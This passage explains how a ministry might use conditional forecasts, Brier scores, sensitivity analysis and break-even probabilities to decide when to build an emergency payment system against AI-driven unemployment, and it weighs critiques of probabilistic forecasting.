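Suppose the emergency payment system would be needed if unemployment rose above 8 per cent. The probability of that is 19 per cent, below the 25 per cent at which the system pays for itself, so the ministry should wait. If the auditor confirms the speed-up, the probability rises to 40 per cent and the ministry should start building. A system that takes two years to build would be ready at the end of 2030. A ministry that needed three years would have to choose an earlier signpost or pay for some of the preparation now.

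The gap between 40 and 10 per cent also makes the speed-up worth watching. If the two forecasts had been 20 and 18 per cent, the ministry could ignore even exciting news of a speed-up.

In early 2031, the ministry can score one of the two conditional forecasts. If the speed-up did not happen and unemployment stayed low, the 10 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, and the ministry does not score the 40 per cent forecast because its condition was not met. The ministry should ask many such questions, including some that resolve within a year.

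A conditional forecast does not show that the condition causes the outcome. Rapid AI research might coincide with high unemployment because an investment boom sped up the research and the boom's collapse then put people out of work. The ministry could still treat faster research as a warning, but it could not conclude that slowing research would save jobs. To learn about a policy's effects, it would have to ask forecasters what they expected with and without the policy. Even then, their answers might reflect an assumption that a government would adopt the policy only in bad times.

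### When the numbers mislead

Derbyshire and colleagues argue that probabilities are legitimate only when people can list every possibility, as in a game of dice. They call this small-world uncertainty. In the real world, things keep happening that nobody had listed, and they argue that conventional tools hide this by turning uncertainty into calculable risk. For example, they say, bankers before the 2008 financial crisis had an interest in maintaining the illusion that complex debts carried little risk.

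This objection applies only partly to the ministry's questions. Unemployment will either exceed 8 per cent or not, so the list of answers is complete even though the list of causes is not. The 10 per cent probability forecast without a speed-up has to cover every other cause, including a war or a banking crisis that no scenario mentions. The ministry can therefore do the calculation without contradicting itself, but it lacks a good reason to believe that the figure is 10 rather than 25, since past unemployment may be a poor guide to an economy full of AI.

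The record of AI forecasts justifies some caution. Katzke cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on the site Metaculus, in which forecasts about AI only narrowly beat chance. On another set of AI questions, the site's yes-or-no forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, which is better than the 0.25 from answering "50 per cent" every time. Someone who was always 71 per cent sure, and right 71 per cent of the time, would score about the same as Metaculus. Forecasts of this quality contain some information, but they are not precise enough for a minister to treat 19 per cent as clearly different from 25.

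The ministry can find out how much the uncertainty matters by varying its weakest estimate, the chance of a threefold speed-up. If that chance is 10 per cent, the overall probability of high unemployment is 13 per cent. If it is 60 per cent, the overall probability is 28 per cent, and the payment system is worth building now. The decision changes at 50 per cent, so officials who had been arguing about whether AI would transform the economy can instead argue about whether a threefold speed-up is more likely than not, which is a much easier question to study.

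Derbyshire and colleagues also accept that short-term forecasting is often possible when long-term forecasting is not, because fewer things can change in a short time. The argument for probabilities is therefore strongest for clearly observable events in the next few years, such as the results of an audit or the number of junior vacancies, and weakest for events at the distant end of a scenario, such as an AI takeover in 2040.

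For those outcomes, a planner can still work out how high the probability would have to be to justify a precaution. If a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £100 billion, it pays for itself at a probability of 1 in 10,000. Forecasters then only have to judge whether the probability is higher than that. Because this calculation can seem to justify almost any expense if someone imagines a large enough disaster, the ministry should also ask how much each safeguard would reduce the danger and compare it with other uses of the same money.
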